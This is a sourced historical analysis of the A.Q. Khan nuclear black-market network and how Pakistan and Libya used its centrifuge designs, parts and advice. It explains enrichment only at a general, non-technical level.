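# The A.Q. Khan network's centrifuge designs: what Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea achieved with them

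## What the Khan network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan was the Pakistani metallurgist who ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for his country's first nuclear weapons. In the 1970s he built a network of foreign suppliers to equip it. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and some of those suppliers sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They sold gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most enrichment plants now use, along with drawings, parts and advice for making more. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without completing a single connected group of machines, Iran did not test its first complete group until 2006, and North Korea now operates several enrichment plants.

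### Enrichment and the machines that do it

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Only the lighter one, uranium-235, readily sustains the chain reaction that drives reactors and bombs, and it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent uranium-235. Uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the explosive material, which a state can do by enriching uranium or by making plutonium in a reactor.

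The two isotopes are chemically identical, so the centrifuge has to separate them by weight. Operators feed a gaseous uranium compound into a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd slightly more towards the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one a little richer in uranium-235 and the other a little poorer. Because one machine changes the mixture only slightly and handles very little gas, engineers connect many of them into a cascade. Each stage further enriches the gas from the stage before, and machines working side by side within a stage increase the amount of gas processed.

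The Khan network sold two centrifuge models. The older one was called the P-1 in Pakistan, the L-1 in Libya and the IR-1 in Iran. The later P-2, called the L-2 in Libya, does more separative work per machine. Separative work is the standard measure of how much isotope sorting a machine or plant does. It accounts for both the quantity of uranium and how much the isotope shares change, so it allows a fair comparison between a few good machines and many poor ones. Engineers count it in separative work units (SWU), usually per year, which are not units of energy.

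Civilian and military enrichment use the same equipment. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

Production requires hundreds or thousands of nearly identical centrifuges running day and night, and the difficulty grows with the number. If, for illustration, each machine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day, a single machine on a test stand would last almost three years on average, but a plant with 3,000 would lose about three every day. The machines feed one another in cascades, so one failure can upset its neighbours. The plant also needs operators who notice trouble early, a stock of replacements, and a workshop that can keep making them to the same quality, none of which is tested by a short trial with a few skilled people. Libya told inspectors that it had tested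 a single L-1 successfully by October 2000, but eighteen months later none of its cascades was complete, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes.

### How a buying operation became a selling operation

India's 1974 nuclear test made getting a bomb urgent for Pakistan. Khan, then working for the European enrichment industry in the Netherlands, copied its centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. The country lacked the industry to build the machines, so he bought what he needed abroad, mostly from European firms and engineers. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, traces the later sales operation to one part of this procurement network.

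The IAEA learned that Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official as early as January 1984, and that Libya declined. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published technical articles containing information that Western governments kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, suspect that these articles served as advertising, and they date the first major sale, to Iran, to 1987. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced the P-1 with the P-2, which left Khan with a surplus of old machines, and the early trade was largely in such equipment.

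Libya's order after 2000 eventually came to 10,000 of the later machines, enough to make HEU for more than ten weapons a year. The network decided to make the parts, roughly a million of them, outside Pakistan. *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary by Daniel Salisbury for the London defence institute RUSI, describes this as an escalation in which Khan drew much more heavily on private industry. The IAEA found that the know-how still came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated the work and subcontracted the manufacturing. The agency listed entities in thirteen countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

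Other counts differ because they measure different things. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) links the network to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries over its whole life. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) links it to at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen.

Much of what the public knows about the people in the network comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, whose account Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published in a press release. Tahir had met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory, and he went on to organise the later sales. He named, among others, Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for a vacuum-technology company, and Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner's son Urs supervised production at a Malaysian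 factory that made parts for Libya. Tahir had a strong motive to spread the blame, so his account needs some caution, but court cases and inspectors' interviews have since confirmed much of it.

Many participants, including the staff of the Malaysian factory, knew little about what they were helping to build. The factory's roughly 30 permanent staff made precision parts for vehicles and other uses, and believed that the new order was for the oil and gas industry. According to the Inspector General of Police, Urs Tinner took back his drawings as soon as each component was finished and wiped the copies from the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in a 2005 article, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, that the factory supplied about 15% of the components meant for Libya. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa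 made other equipment, and at least one manufacturer in South Africa admitted to prosecutors that he knew what it was for. Most of the goods for Libya passed through Dubai until Western governments had a cargo of parts taken off the ship *BBC China* in October 2003.

Tahir described a "loose network, without a rigid hierarchy". Fitzpatrick largely agrees: Khan made the deals, but some intermediaries started deals of their own.

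Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, commenting on reporting by the journalist Steve Coll, named greed as the network's central motive. He also called most of the central players "well-to-do Anglo-Saxons", though they included Germans, Swiss, Turks and a Sri Lankan. The sales certainly brought in money. Tahir said that Iran paid about $3 million for two containers of used machines in the mid-1990s. The CIA believed that Libya had paid $100 million, but RUSI recounts that when CIA officers mentioned this figure to the Libyans, they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan himself was also driven by pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology. Neither religion nor solidarity among Muslim states can explain the dealings with North Korea.

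The extent of the Pakistani state's involvement in the sales remains unsettled. Khan said in 2004 that he had acted alone, but later withdrew the confession. Clary considers him largely a rogue actor. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) summarises a conference session at which David Albright, a physicist and former inspector, said that the transfers to North Korea appear to have had some higher-level support, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. The International Institute for Strategic Studies also judged the Libyan sales almost exclusively private, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. State involvement matters because a government that approves a transfer can let foreign engineers into its laboratories, while a private dealer can mostly supply just goods and documents.

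### The kinds of help on offer

The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), which announced sanctions on thirteen people and three companies, called the network "one stop shopping" for countries that wanted nuclear weapons. Few customers bought everything it offered. Its offerings fall into six categories.

Drawings and manuals came first and were the easiest to copy. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of designs and detailed manufacturing instructions the key to its success. Much of it was electronic, which worried the IAEA because files are easy to pass on. Buyers could test sample and used machines, take them apart and compare them with the drawings. Buyers who received loose parts did not have to make their own while the supply lasted. Manufacturing equipment was meant to end that dependence by letting them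 produce the parts themselves. The network also had experienced people train the buyers' technicians, and it provided continuing advice when machines failed.

The table below shows what each customer probably received, based on Albright and Hinderstein, the IAEA, the Inspector General of Police, the State Department and RUSI. The North Korean column is the least certain.

| Kind of help | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
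|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and manuals | P-1 from 1987; P-2 by the mid-1990s | Some L-1 documents in 1991; manufacturing information for almost all parts later | Centrifuge designs |
| Sample or used machines | Samples in the late 1980s; a larger batch of old machines in the mid-1990s | 20 assembled L-1s in 1997; two L-2s in 2000 | About two dozen, around 2000 |
| Parts | A few early on; more in the mid-1990s | Parts for 200 more L-1s; many L-2 parts from late 2002, but no complete machines | Some components |
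| Manufacturing equipment | Not established | A workshop to make centrifuge parts, largely delivered by 2003 | Not established; some measuring equipment |
| Training | Not established | Courses for technicians, including two trips to Spain | Visits to Khan's laboratory, which Pakistan says concerned conventional weapons |
| Continuing advice | Thirteen official meetings between 1994 and 1999 | Promised for assembly and operation of the plant | Little known |

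The quality of the goods varied. RUSI notes that some of the second-hand equipment was so poor that Khan had to send replacements. The network also gave Libya documents on the design of a nuclear weapon, but weapon design is separate from the ability to enrich uranium.

### What documents carry and what they do not

A list of deliveries shows little about what the buyers learned. To judge that, students of proliferation distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge, a distinction that Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, so people gain it by practice or from someone who has it. For example, a driving manual can explain which pedal works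 the clutch, but learners need practice to know how far to lift their foot before the car stalls.

The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives a laboratory example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read papers by its inventor's group at Berkeley, but they often could not get one to work until they hired somebody from Berkeley.

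The boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge can shift, however, when skill is built into equipment. Dennis points out that copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and that laboratories now buy a machine for the job. Similarly, the buyer of a used, assembled centrifuge benefits from the assembler's skill without having to acquire it, but somebody needs that skill once the machine breaks or the buyer wants a thousand more. Of the six kinds of help, drawings and manuals are therefore almost entirely explicit knowledge, training and advice are the main channels for tacit knowledge, and machines and parts fall somewhere between.

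Buyers also differ in what they can do with the same delivery. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a study of business firms, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, just as a student who has mastered algebra finds calculus easier. It also depends on whether knowledge reaches the people in the organisation who can use it. For a state with a centrifuge programme, absorptive capacity means engineers and machinists, an industry that can make precise parts, money over many years, and managers who can coordinate the work. The Libyan official who met Khan in January 1984 later told the IAEA that the country had turned down the offer because it did not have the people to set up such a programme.

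Soon after the network's exposure, opinions differed widely on how much time its help saved the recipients. The State Department maintained that Khan's customers could "leapfrog" the slow early stages, while *Ringing In Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) found that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly.

The time a country took to make use of the designs depends partly on how one measures it. One can start counting at the first drawings or the first serious order, and stop when one machine spins, when a cascade is complete, or when a plant has run for months and produced enriched uranium in quantity. The last of these matters most for a weapons programme, and a country can reach the first two without being close to it. Calendar time also includes years with little engineering work, so a gap of two decades between a blueprint and a working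 plant may represent much less than two decades of work. The UN embargo of 1992 left much of the equipment that Libya had ordered in storage in Dubai. Iran, under diplomatic pressure, suspended its enrichment programme in November 2003 and did not resume enrichment until January 2006.

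## Pakistan: the first country to work from the designs

Pakistan started a centrifuge project in 1975 because Khan had offered to help, twelve years before he made his first major sale abroad. Khan, who had copied the design documents, soon ran the laboratory, an advantage that no later buyer had to the same degree. Pakistan's engineers still needed years to turn the plans into a machine they could make in quantity, and they relied on foreign suppliers throughout.

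### How Khan got access

The designs came from Urenco, a company that British, German and Dutch partners founded in 1971 to enrich uranium for power reactors. The Dutch partner gave some of its engineering work to FDO, an Amsterdam consultancy, which hired Khan as a metallurgist in May 1972. Urenco's rules required the three governments to approve any outsider who would handle sensitive centrifuge information. Albright writes in *Peddling Peril*, a 2010 book on the nuclear black market, that FDO avoided applying for this approval by presenting Khan's job as metallurgical research that would not require such access. The Dutch security service checked him and found nothing suspicious, and the economics ministry cleared him for low-level Dutch information only.

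His colleagues liked him and paid little attention to these limits. In 1974 FDO had more German documents than it could translate, so it asked Khan, who was fluent in German and Dutch, to help. The work took him to the "brain box", a temporary building beside the enrichment plant at Almelo, where he could read secret designs and manufacturing documents. He spent 16 days there and elsewhere translating details of the German machine, according to *The Khan Affair* (2021), an article summarising a British government file on the case. FDO also let him take papers home, where his wife, who had no clearance, translated some of them.

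After India's nuclear test in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services, and the two met in Karachi that December. Early in 1975 the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, under Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), began a secret centrifuge project. A.Q. Khan went back to FDO for most of that year and, by Albright's account, sent a steady stream of information to a Pakistani official in Brussels. In mid-1975 he asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to photograph centrifuge drawings at his house. Veerman's statement to Dutch investigators about this appears in a report in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

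By the autumn, European firms had noticed orders that only somebody with inside knowledge of Urenco could have written, and security officials connected one of the orders to Khan. FDO moved him to less sensitive work. The economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, chose not to have him arrested. Lubbers was worried mainly about American and Japanese competitors, and later said that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment, to be honest". Khan flew home with his family on 15 December 1975 and resigned by letter a month later.

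The Dutch government neither investigated what he might have taken nor warned Britain and Germany. An official inquiry followed only in 1979, and its published version went to parliament in February 1980. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* ("Parliament gets heavily sanitised version of Khan report") quotes the inquiry's finding that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. The ministries released the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, in December 2005. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983. An appeal overturned the verdict two years later because he had never received a proper summons, and did not address what he had taken.

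Whether Khan joined FDO intending to spy is still unclear. The Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him, while Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him early in his time at FDO. *The Khan Affair* puts much of the blame on the Dutch, because his employer gave him papers he should never have seen.

### What the plans lacked

Khan had seen a great deal, but he was a metallurgist who had worked around the centrifuge project and had not designed the machines. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Montgomery uses Pakistan to argue that the stolen plans were much less useful than is usually claimed. He writes that Urenco had already given up the design when Khan copied it, citing Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate,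 citing Mansoor Ahmed's history of the Pakistani programme. He adds that the plans came without the designers' reasons for their choices.

Drawings that don't explain the design cause trouble as soon as a workshop cannot make a part exactly as drawn. An engineer who doesn't know why the designer chose a feature can't judge whether a substitute will do, and must either copy the drawing exactly, including any mistakes, or find out by trial which features matter. Errors in the drawings make this worse, because a part may fail through poor workmanship or a wrong drawing, and the failure looks the same either way.

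Khan's conduct supports Montgomery here, because someone with a complete and reliable set of plans would have had less need to seek more help. Within weeks of leaving the Netherlands, Khan wrote to Veerman asking for the home address of a colleague who was an expert in the mass production of centrifuge parts. Veerman refused, but later learned that Khan had reached the colleague anyway. Khan and his intermediaries kept approaching Urenco staff and contractors for more information after 1975, according to *The Khan Affair*, and staff received offers of trips to Pakistan.

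The claim that the design was obsolete is less certain. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, Dutch investigators noted in July 1979 that Khan had also had access to a newer Dutch machine, then still under development. The group adds that experts consulted by the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* saw a resemblance between parts of the P-1 and that machine. The Dutch radio programme Argos went further and reported that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya derived from the more advanced technology. Specialists also disagree about the P-1's origin. Albright traces it to a Dutch design, while a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) traces it to a German one. Pakistan may therefore have combined an abandoned model with ideas from a later one. If so, the stolen material was more modern than Montgomery allows but hardly more complete, since Urenco's engineers had not finished the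 newer machine.

### What Pakistan gave up to use them

Montgomery, again drawing on Ahmed, writes that in 1975 Pakistan had plans for a simpler centrifuge of its own. When it dropped that project in favour of Khan's designs, it had to redo all its planning for enrichment, which caused delays. The new machine was also too demanding for the country's workshops, so Pakistan had to buy abroad what it could not make.

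Khan had visited Urenco's suppliers as part of his job, and he brought home a list of about 100 firms that sold centrifuge parts and materials. In an article for the Acronym Institute, Clary suggests that this list was perhaps more important than the designs. In one early purchase, Pakistan bought thousands of tubes, probably for centrifuges, in the Netherlands. British officials counted 6,200, while the Dutch government's report to parliament put the number at 6,500, according to a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. Khan visited the factory that made the tubes, and he could keep travelling to the Netherlands because the Dutch did not grasp how serious the case was until 1979.

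Buying abroad also made the programme easier to notice, and suppliers had already become suspicious in 1975. Senior US officials learned of the centrifuge project in 1978 and tried to slow it from then on. Albright and Hinderstein reported in 2006, three decades after Khan's return, that Pakistan's weapons programme still needed foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments.

In July 1976, after quarrels inside the atomic energy commission, Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory with autonomous control over enrichment. It later became Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), at Kahuta near Islamabad. The commission kept working on plutonium and weapon design, and the two organisations competed for years. Montgomery lists this rivalry and the near-absence of oversight over Khan among the things that held Pakistan back.

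The rivalry between A.Q. Khan and Munir Khan also makes the evidence less reliable, because each camp has had reasons to belittle the other and A.Q. Khan promoted himself as the father of the bomb. Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* is the best available check on A.Q. Khan's version because it draws on interviews with surviving participants and previously unpublished documents, including a June 1976 letter in which A.Q. Khan described the state of the centrifuge project to Munir Khan. But Ahmed worked partly from Munir Khan's personal papers, so his low opinion of the stolen plans comes at least partly from the side that lost control of the project. His opinion still deserves weight because it fits the fact that A.Q. Khan kept looking for more information after 1975.

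### Six years to a finished design

Khan said that within two years his laboratory had working prototypes and was "going at full speed" to build the plant at Kahuta. The Carnegie chronology supports his timing for the prototypes. It dates the first working P-1 prototypes to 1978 and Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to 4 April of that year, 21 months after Khan got his own laboratory and a little over three years after the project began.

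Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, against an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines unaided. His six years and Khan's two can both be right, because Kemp counts the time to a finished design, which came after the first spinning machine but before a working plant. A prototype can enrich a little gas on a test stand while its builders are still changing parts that break or that the workshop cannot make reliably. Counted from the start of the project in 1975, the six years end in about 1981, some three years after the first enrichment. Counted from the founding of Khan's laboratory, they end in 1982.

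Kemp had unusually good access for this estimate. He told MIT News that his study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan. But people recalling a secret project decades later may disagree about when it began and when the design was finished, and shifting either date by a year changes the result noticeably. Comparing six years with two also doesn't show how much of the delay came from the flawed plans alone, because Pakistan was building a more demanding machine, had a weaker industry than many of the countries in the comparison, and was in the middle of a bureaucratic fight.

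### What Pakistan achieved, and whether it needed the help

Pakistan used West European imports to build enough centrifuges to enrich hundreds of pounds of uranium, sufficient for a small nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons. Jack Boureston reports in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that by 1992 Western intelligence agencies had put the country's enrichment capacity at between 9,000 and 15,000 SWU a year. That capacity allowed Pakistan to make HEU for the several weapons it tested in 1998. IAEA inspectors later found traces of HEU on the two complete P-2 machines that Libya had received in 2000, as one would expect if Pakistan had already used them.

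Albright holds that Pakistan could not have done this alone, because its industry could not produce the specialised metals that the machines needed and lacked the equipment and technicians to make the parts well enough. Khan agreed, writing that building up that industry first would have "cost an enormous amount of time" and that he was sure the project would have ended at an early stage. Khan had an interest in this conclusion because it made his contacts indispensable, but Albright has spent much of his career exposing him and had no such interest.

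Kemp, by contrast, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Albright is writing about the machines that Pakistan chose to copy and Kemp about a simpler kind. Their real disagreement is about what Pakistan's engineers would have managed in the late 1970s if they had kept to their own project, and Pakistan dropped that project too early for anyone to know. Kemp himself thinks technology was once a real barrier that gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, so Pakistan started when the barrier was only beginning to fall.

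Before Khan was involved, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that published the report, cites Pakistan as a case in which this later happened. Besides the drawings, Pakistan had a scientist who had spent more than three years among the engineers, suppliers who already made parts for Urenco, and a government willing to pay for both. Its success is therefore weak evidence that drawings alone would have been enough.

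### The P-2 and the machines left over

In the mid-1980s, Khan's laboratory began to replace the P-1 with the better P-2, which it adapted from a German machine. Khan had obtained the designs for that machine about a decade earlier, while working at FDO. Pakistan has since continued to expand its enrichment program. *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, by Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, describes heavy investment in its facilities, including a large plant that the government says will make reactor fuel.

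This change left Pakistan with surplus P-1 parts and retired machines, which Khan went on to sell. The country had spent years and a great deal of foreign currency on them. Montgomery says the buyers received used and broken parts for a weak centrifuge, without the skill or quality control needed to reproduce them.

The drawings had improved at least somewhat by the time Iran bought them. When IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a Dutch design with distinctive alterations. Iran had evidently bought a version that Khan's network had already worked on, so it could skip some of the research Pakistan had needed to do.

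## Libya: two decades and no complete cascade

Libya placed the largest order the Khan network ever received, but it had not completed a single cascade when it gave up its programme in December 2003. The failure is unusually well documented because Libya then opened its sites to inspectors, and the IAEA spent almost five years checking what Libya told it. The IAEA's September 2008 report (GOV/2008/39) is the fullest public account of what Libya bought and how far it got.

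Much of that account rests on what Libyan officials chose to disclose. In December 2003 they gave the agency a four-page timeline that dated their dealings with the network from 1995. In 2007 members of the network told inspectors that the contacts went back further, and Libya admitted that one of its officials had met Khan in 1984. Peter Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that nothing suggested Libya had left these meetings out to keep a weapons option.

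The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" if it agreed with everything the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It judged Libya's account of the 1980s and of its 1991 purchase "not inconsistent". Most of the paperwork from those years had disappeared, which Libya blamed on repeated reorganisations. The agency judged Libya's account of the large orders after 2000 "consistent", because inspectors could examine the equipment, follow the payments and shipments, and interview the sellers.

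### Ten years with a foreign expert

Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 and soon began trying to acquire nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, Libya reportedly tried to buy them from China in 1970. In 1973 it tried to buy an older type of enrichment equipment from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale.

In the early 1980s Libya set out to develop its own centrifuge. It hired a European expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, who worked with Libyan technicians until 1992. Inspectors later found parts of two types of centrifuge from this period, with no trace of uranium on them. Libya said the project had never produced a working machine.

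The expert had relevant experience, according to the IAEA, and was available for about a decade. Tacit knowledge usually passes through this kind of help, so its failure here suggests problems with the people and institutions that received it. *Unclear Physics*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, is a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes based on archives and interviews with scientists and officials. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), her summary of the book, describes Libyan scientists who often did not come to work. The regime could not dismiss them because it had too few scientists. It hired foreigners to fill the gaps, many of them Egyptians, and some of the Egyptians went on strike during a conflict between Egypt and Libya in 1977.

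Some equipment also broke, and nobody knew how to repair it. Technicians left other items in their packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the centrifuge work of the 1980s brought "zero results". NTI writes that Libya gained expertise that was useful later, but little in the later record supports this.

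Khan made his offer of January 1984 while this project was under way. The Libyans rightly thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great for them, but they did little afterwards to change that. In her chapter on Libya in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), Braut-Hegghammer cites Egyptian experts who worked at the country's nuclear research centre in the 1970s. By their account, the regime needed some persuasion to send students abroad to study nuclear science. Those who came back were very capable and understood what a weapons project would require, but there were too few of them to run one.

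### The purchase of 1991

Khan held further meetings with a different Libyan official between late 1989 and January 1991, and this time they reached a deal. Libya received some L-1 design documents and components in January 1991, but no complete machine. The next month it set up a committee of scientists to study the drawings and advise the minister in charge.

Libya told the IAEA that nothing came of this because the information was not worth what Libya had paid for it and because the UN embargo of 1992 had prevented the two sides from carrying out the agreement. Crail emphasises the first reason and writes that Libya opted out of a deal for complete machines, while Braut-Hegghammer emphasises the sanctions, which included a ban on air travel to the country.

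Both reasons may be true, but the goods left in Dubai make the embargo the likelier explanation for the missing hardware. The network had evidently gone ahead with the order, and Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen and received some of the equipment stored there. The complaint about price is harder to judge. The drawings may have been poor or incomplete, as Pakistan's originals apparently were. But after ten years of failing to build a centrifuge, Libya was also badly placed to judge what the drawings were worth, and would have found even good ones hard to use.

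### Machines in hand, 1995 to 2002

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear work and went back to the network. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1s and parts for another 200. These were old stock, and at least one of the casings, the outer shells that enclose the spinning part, had been used in Pakistan until 1987.

Buying finished machines should have let Libya skip the stage at which its own project had failed, but it still took about three years, until October 2000, to test a single machine successfully. Late that year Libya began to install three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Libyan technicians had to assemble at least 72 of these 92 machines from parts. In April 2002 Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. By then the cascades had reached different stages, and the IAEA stated in 2008 that none was complete. NTI writes that Libya had fully assembled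 the smallest one, which would still have been only a beginning. The IAEA's statement deserves more weight because it followed four more years of inquiry.

The IAEA reported in May 2004 that Libya had carried out two successful high-speed tests of L-1s between May and December 2002, after the move. Its inspectors took samples that included pieces of crashed rotors, the spinning parts of the machine, so some attempts had evidently ended in breakdown. Five years after the first delivery, Libya was still testing whether its machines would run, whereas Pakistan had enriched its first uranium 21 months after Khan got his own laboratory.

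Libya said it had never put uranium into any of these machines. Inspectors had reason to doubt this at first, because they found particles of enriched uranium on the floor of the test area and on several pieces of equipment. Libya's explanation was that the particles had arrived on foreign equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge components for comparison, and after analysing them the agency concluded that Libya's explanation was consistent with its findings.

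Libya probably did not lack written instructions. It gave inspectors a computer disk with a full set of L-1 drawings and manuals for assembling and testing the machine, and a second disk with similar material for the L-2. The IAEA did not say when Libya had received the disks, so the technicians may not have had them in 1997.

Foreign experts trained Libyans in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East in supporting skills such as welding and quality control. Libya said that nobody gave its staff practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. It had a motive to say so, because it wanted to appear harmless, but the agency's later inquiries into the training found nothing to contradict the claim. Libya had therefore bought old machines and instructions for assembling them, but none of its staff had learned the work from someone who did it.

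### The order for 10,000 machines

In September 2000 the network delivered two sample L-2s, one of which was unfit for use with uranium gas, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order. Albright and Hinderstein place the order in the late 1990s, and Braut-Hegghammer dates it to 1997. The IAEA's later date is probably more accurate for the firm order, since the agency had payment and shipping records, though talks may well have begun earlier. If the IAEA's date is right, Libya ordered an industrial plant at about the time it first got a single L-1 to run.

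The network was offering a turnkey plant, delivered complete and ready to operate. The order covered the centrifuges and the equipment for feeding gas into them, collecting the product and powering the machines. In late 2001, Libya also bought a precision machine workshop through the network, code-named Workshop 1001. Its machine tools and furnaces came mostly from or through Europe, particularly Spain and Italy. The workshop was meant to make additional centrifuges after the first 10,000 had arrived, either to replace broken ones or to enlarge the plant. So when deliveries from abroad fell short, Libya had no established production of its own to fall back on.

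L-2 components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya had a great many of them but could not have assembled a single centrifuge, because no rotating parts had arrived. The rotor separates the isotopes, and the other parts hold it, drive it or carry gas to and from it. The parts were made in several countries, and assembly could not start until every kind had arrived. The L-2 components were still in unopened boxes when inspectors examined them in January 2004.

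Early White House accounts suggested that Libya had thousands of centrifuges, and the press circulated a figure of 4,000. The Independent's *White House 'exaggerated extent of WMD breakthrough'* reported that Albright's institute had found that this number referred only to casings. "We doubt they had more than two which had rotors," Albright said, presumably meaning the two L-2 samples, since Libya also had its 20 old L-1s. In March 2004 American officials showed journalists some of the Libyan equipment at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee. The Mail & Guardian's *Libya's nuclear secrets unveiled in Tennessee* (2004) called the event a PR exercise and described about a dozen metal pipes, which officials identified as casings. Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment* reported that guards with assault rifles surrounded the display tent.

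Libya received only two complete L-2s, both samples, and at most one could have enriched uranium. The Washington Institute cited media reports that visiting American and British teams had seen centrifuges and parts that appeared to be in working order. That may have been true of the L-1s, but not of the large L-2 order.

Some of what Libya ordered never arrived. In August 2004 the IAEA was still looking for a consignment of equipment for handling uranium gas in the L-2 plant. During a training visit to another African country, Libyan engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 machines. The makers apparently held this equipment back after Libya changed its policy. A State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* gave three possible explanations for missing centrifuge components: the suppliers had cheated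 Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

### The *BBC China* and the decision to stop

By early 2003 the British and American governments had enough evidence about the network to decide to shut it down, and they chose to seize a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya on the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship. In early October, American and British intelligence worked with the Italian and German authorities to divert the ship to Italy, where the Italians and Germans removed the parts. President Bush publicly credited the Germans and Italians, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*, while NTI says British and American ships intercepted the vessel. The search missed one container of L-2 components, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the programme had ended. Libya reported it to the IAEA.

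Libya had been talking to Britain and the United States for months before the seizure. Braut-Hegghammer writes that it had offered to negotiate as early as 1992 and again in 1999. Both times, the United States refused to discuss other matters until Libya had settled the case of the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, which its agents were accused of carrying out. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan negotiators raised the weapons programmes again, and within six months the three governments had agreed on a way to dismantle them. Libya kept buying centrifuge parts throughout the talks. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it was giving up its nuclear and other banned weapons programmes, and it briefed the head of the IAEA the next day. It also handed over documents on nuclear weapon design that it had received from the network, and said it had done no work on them.

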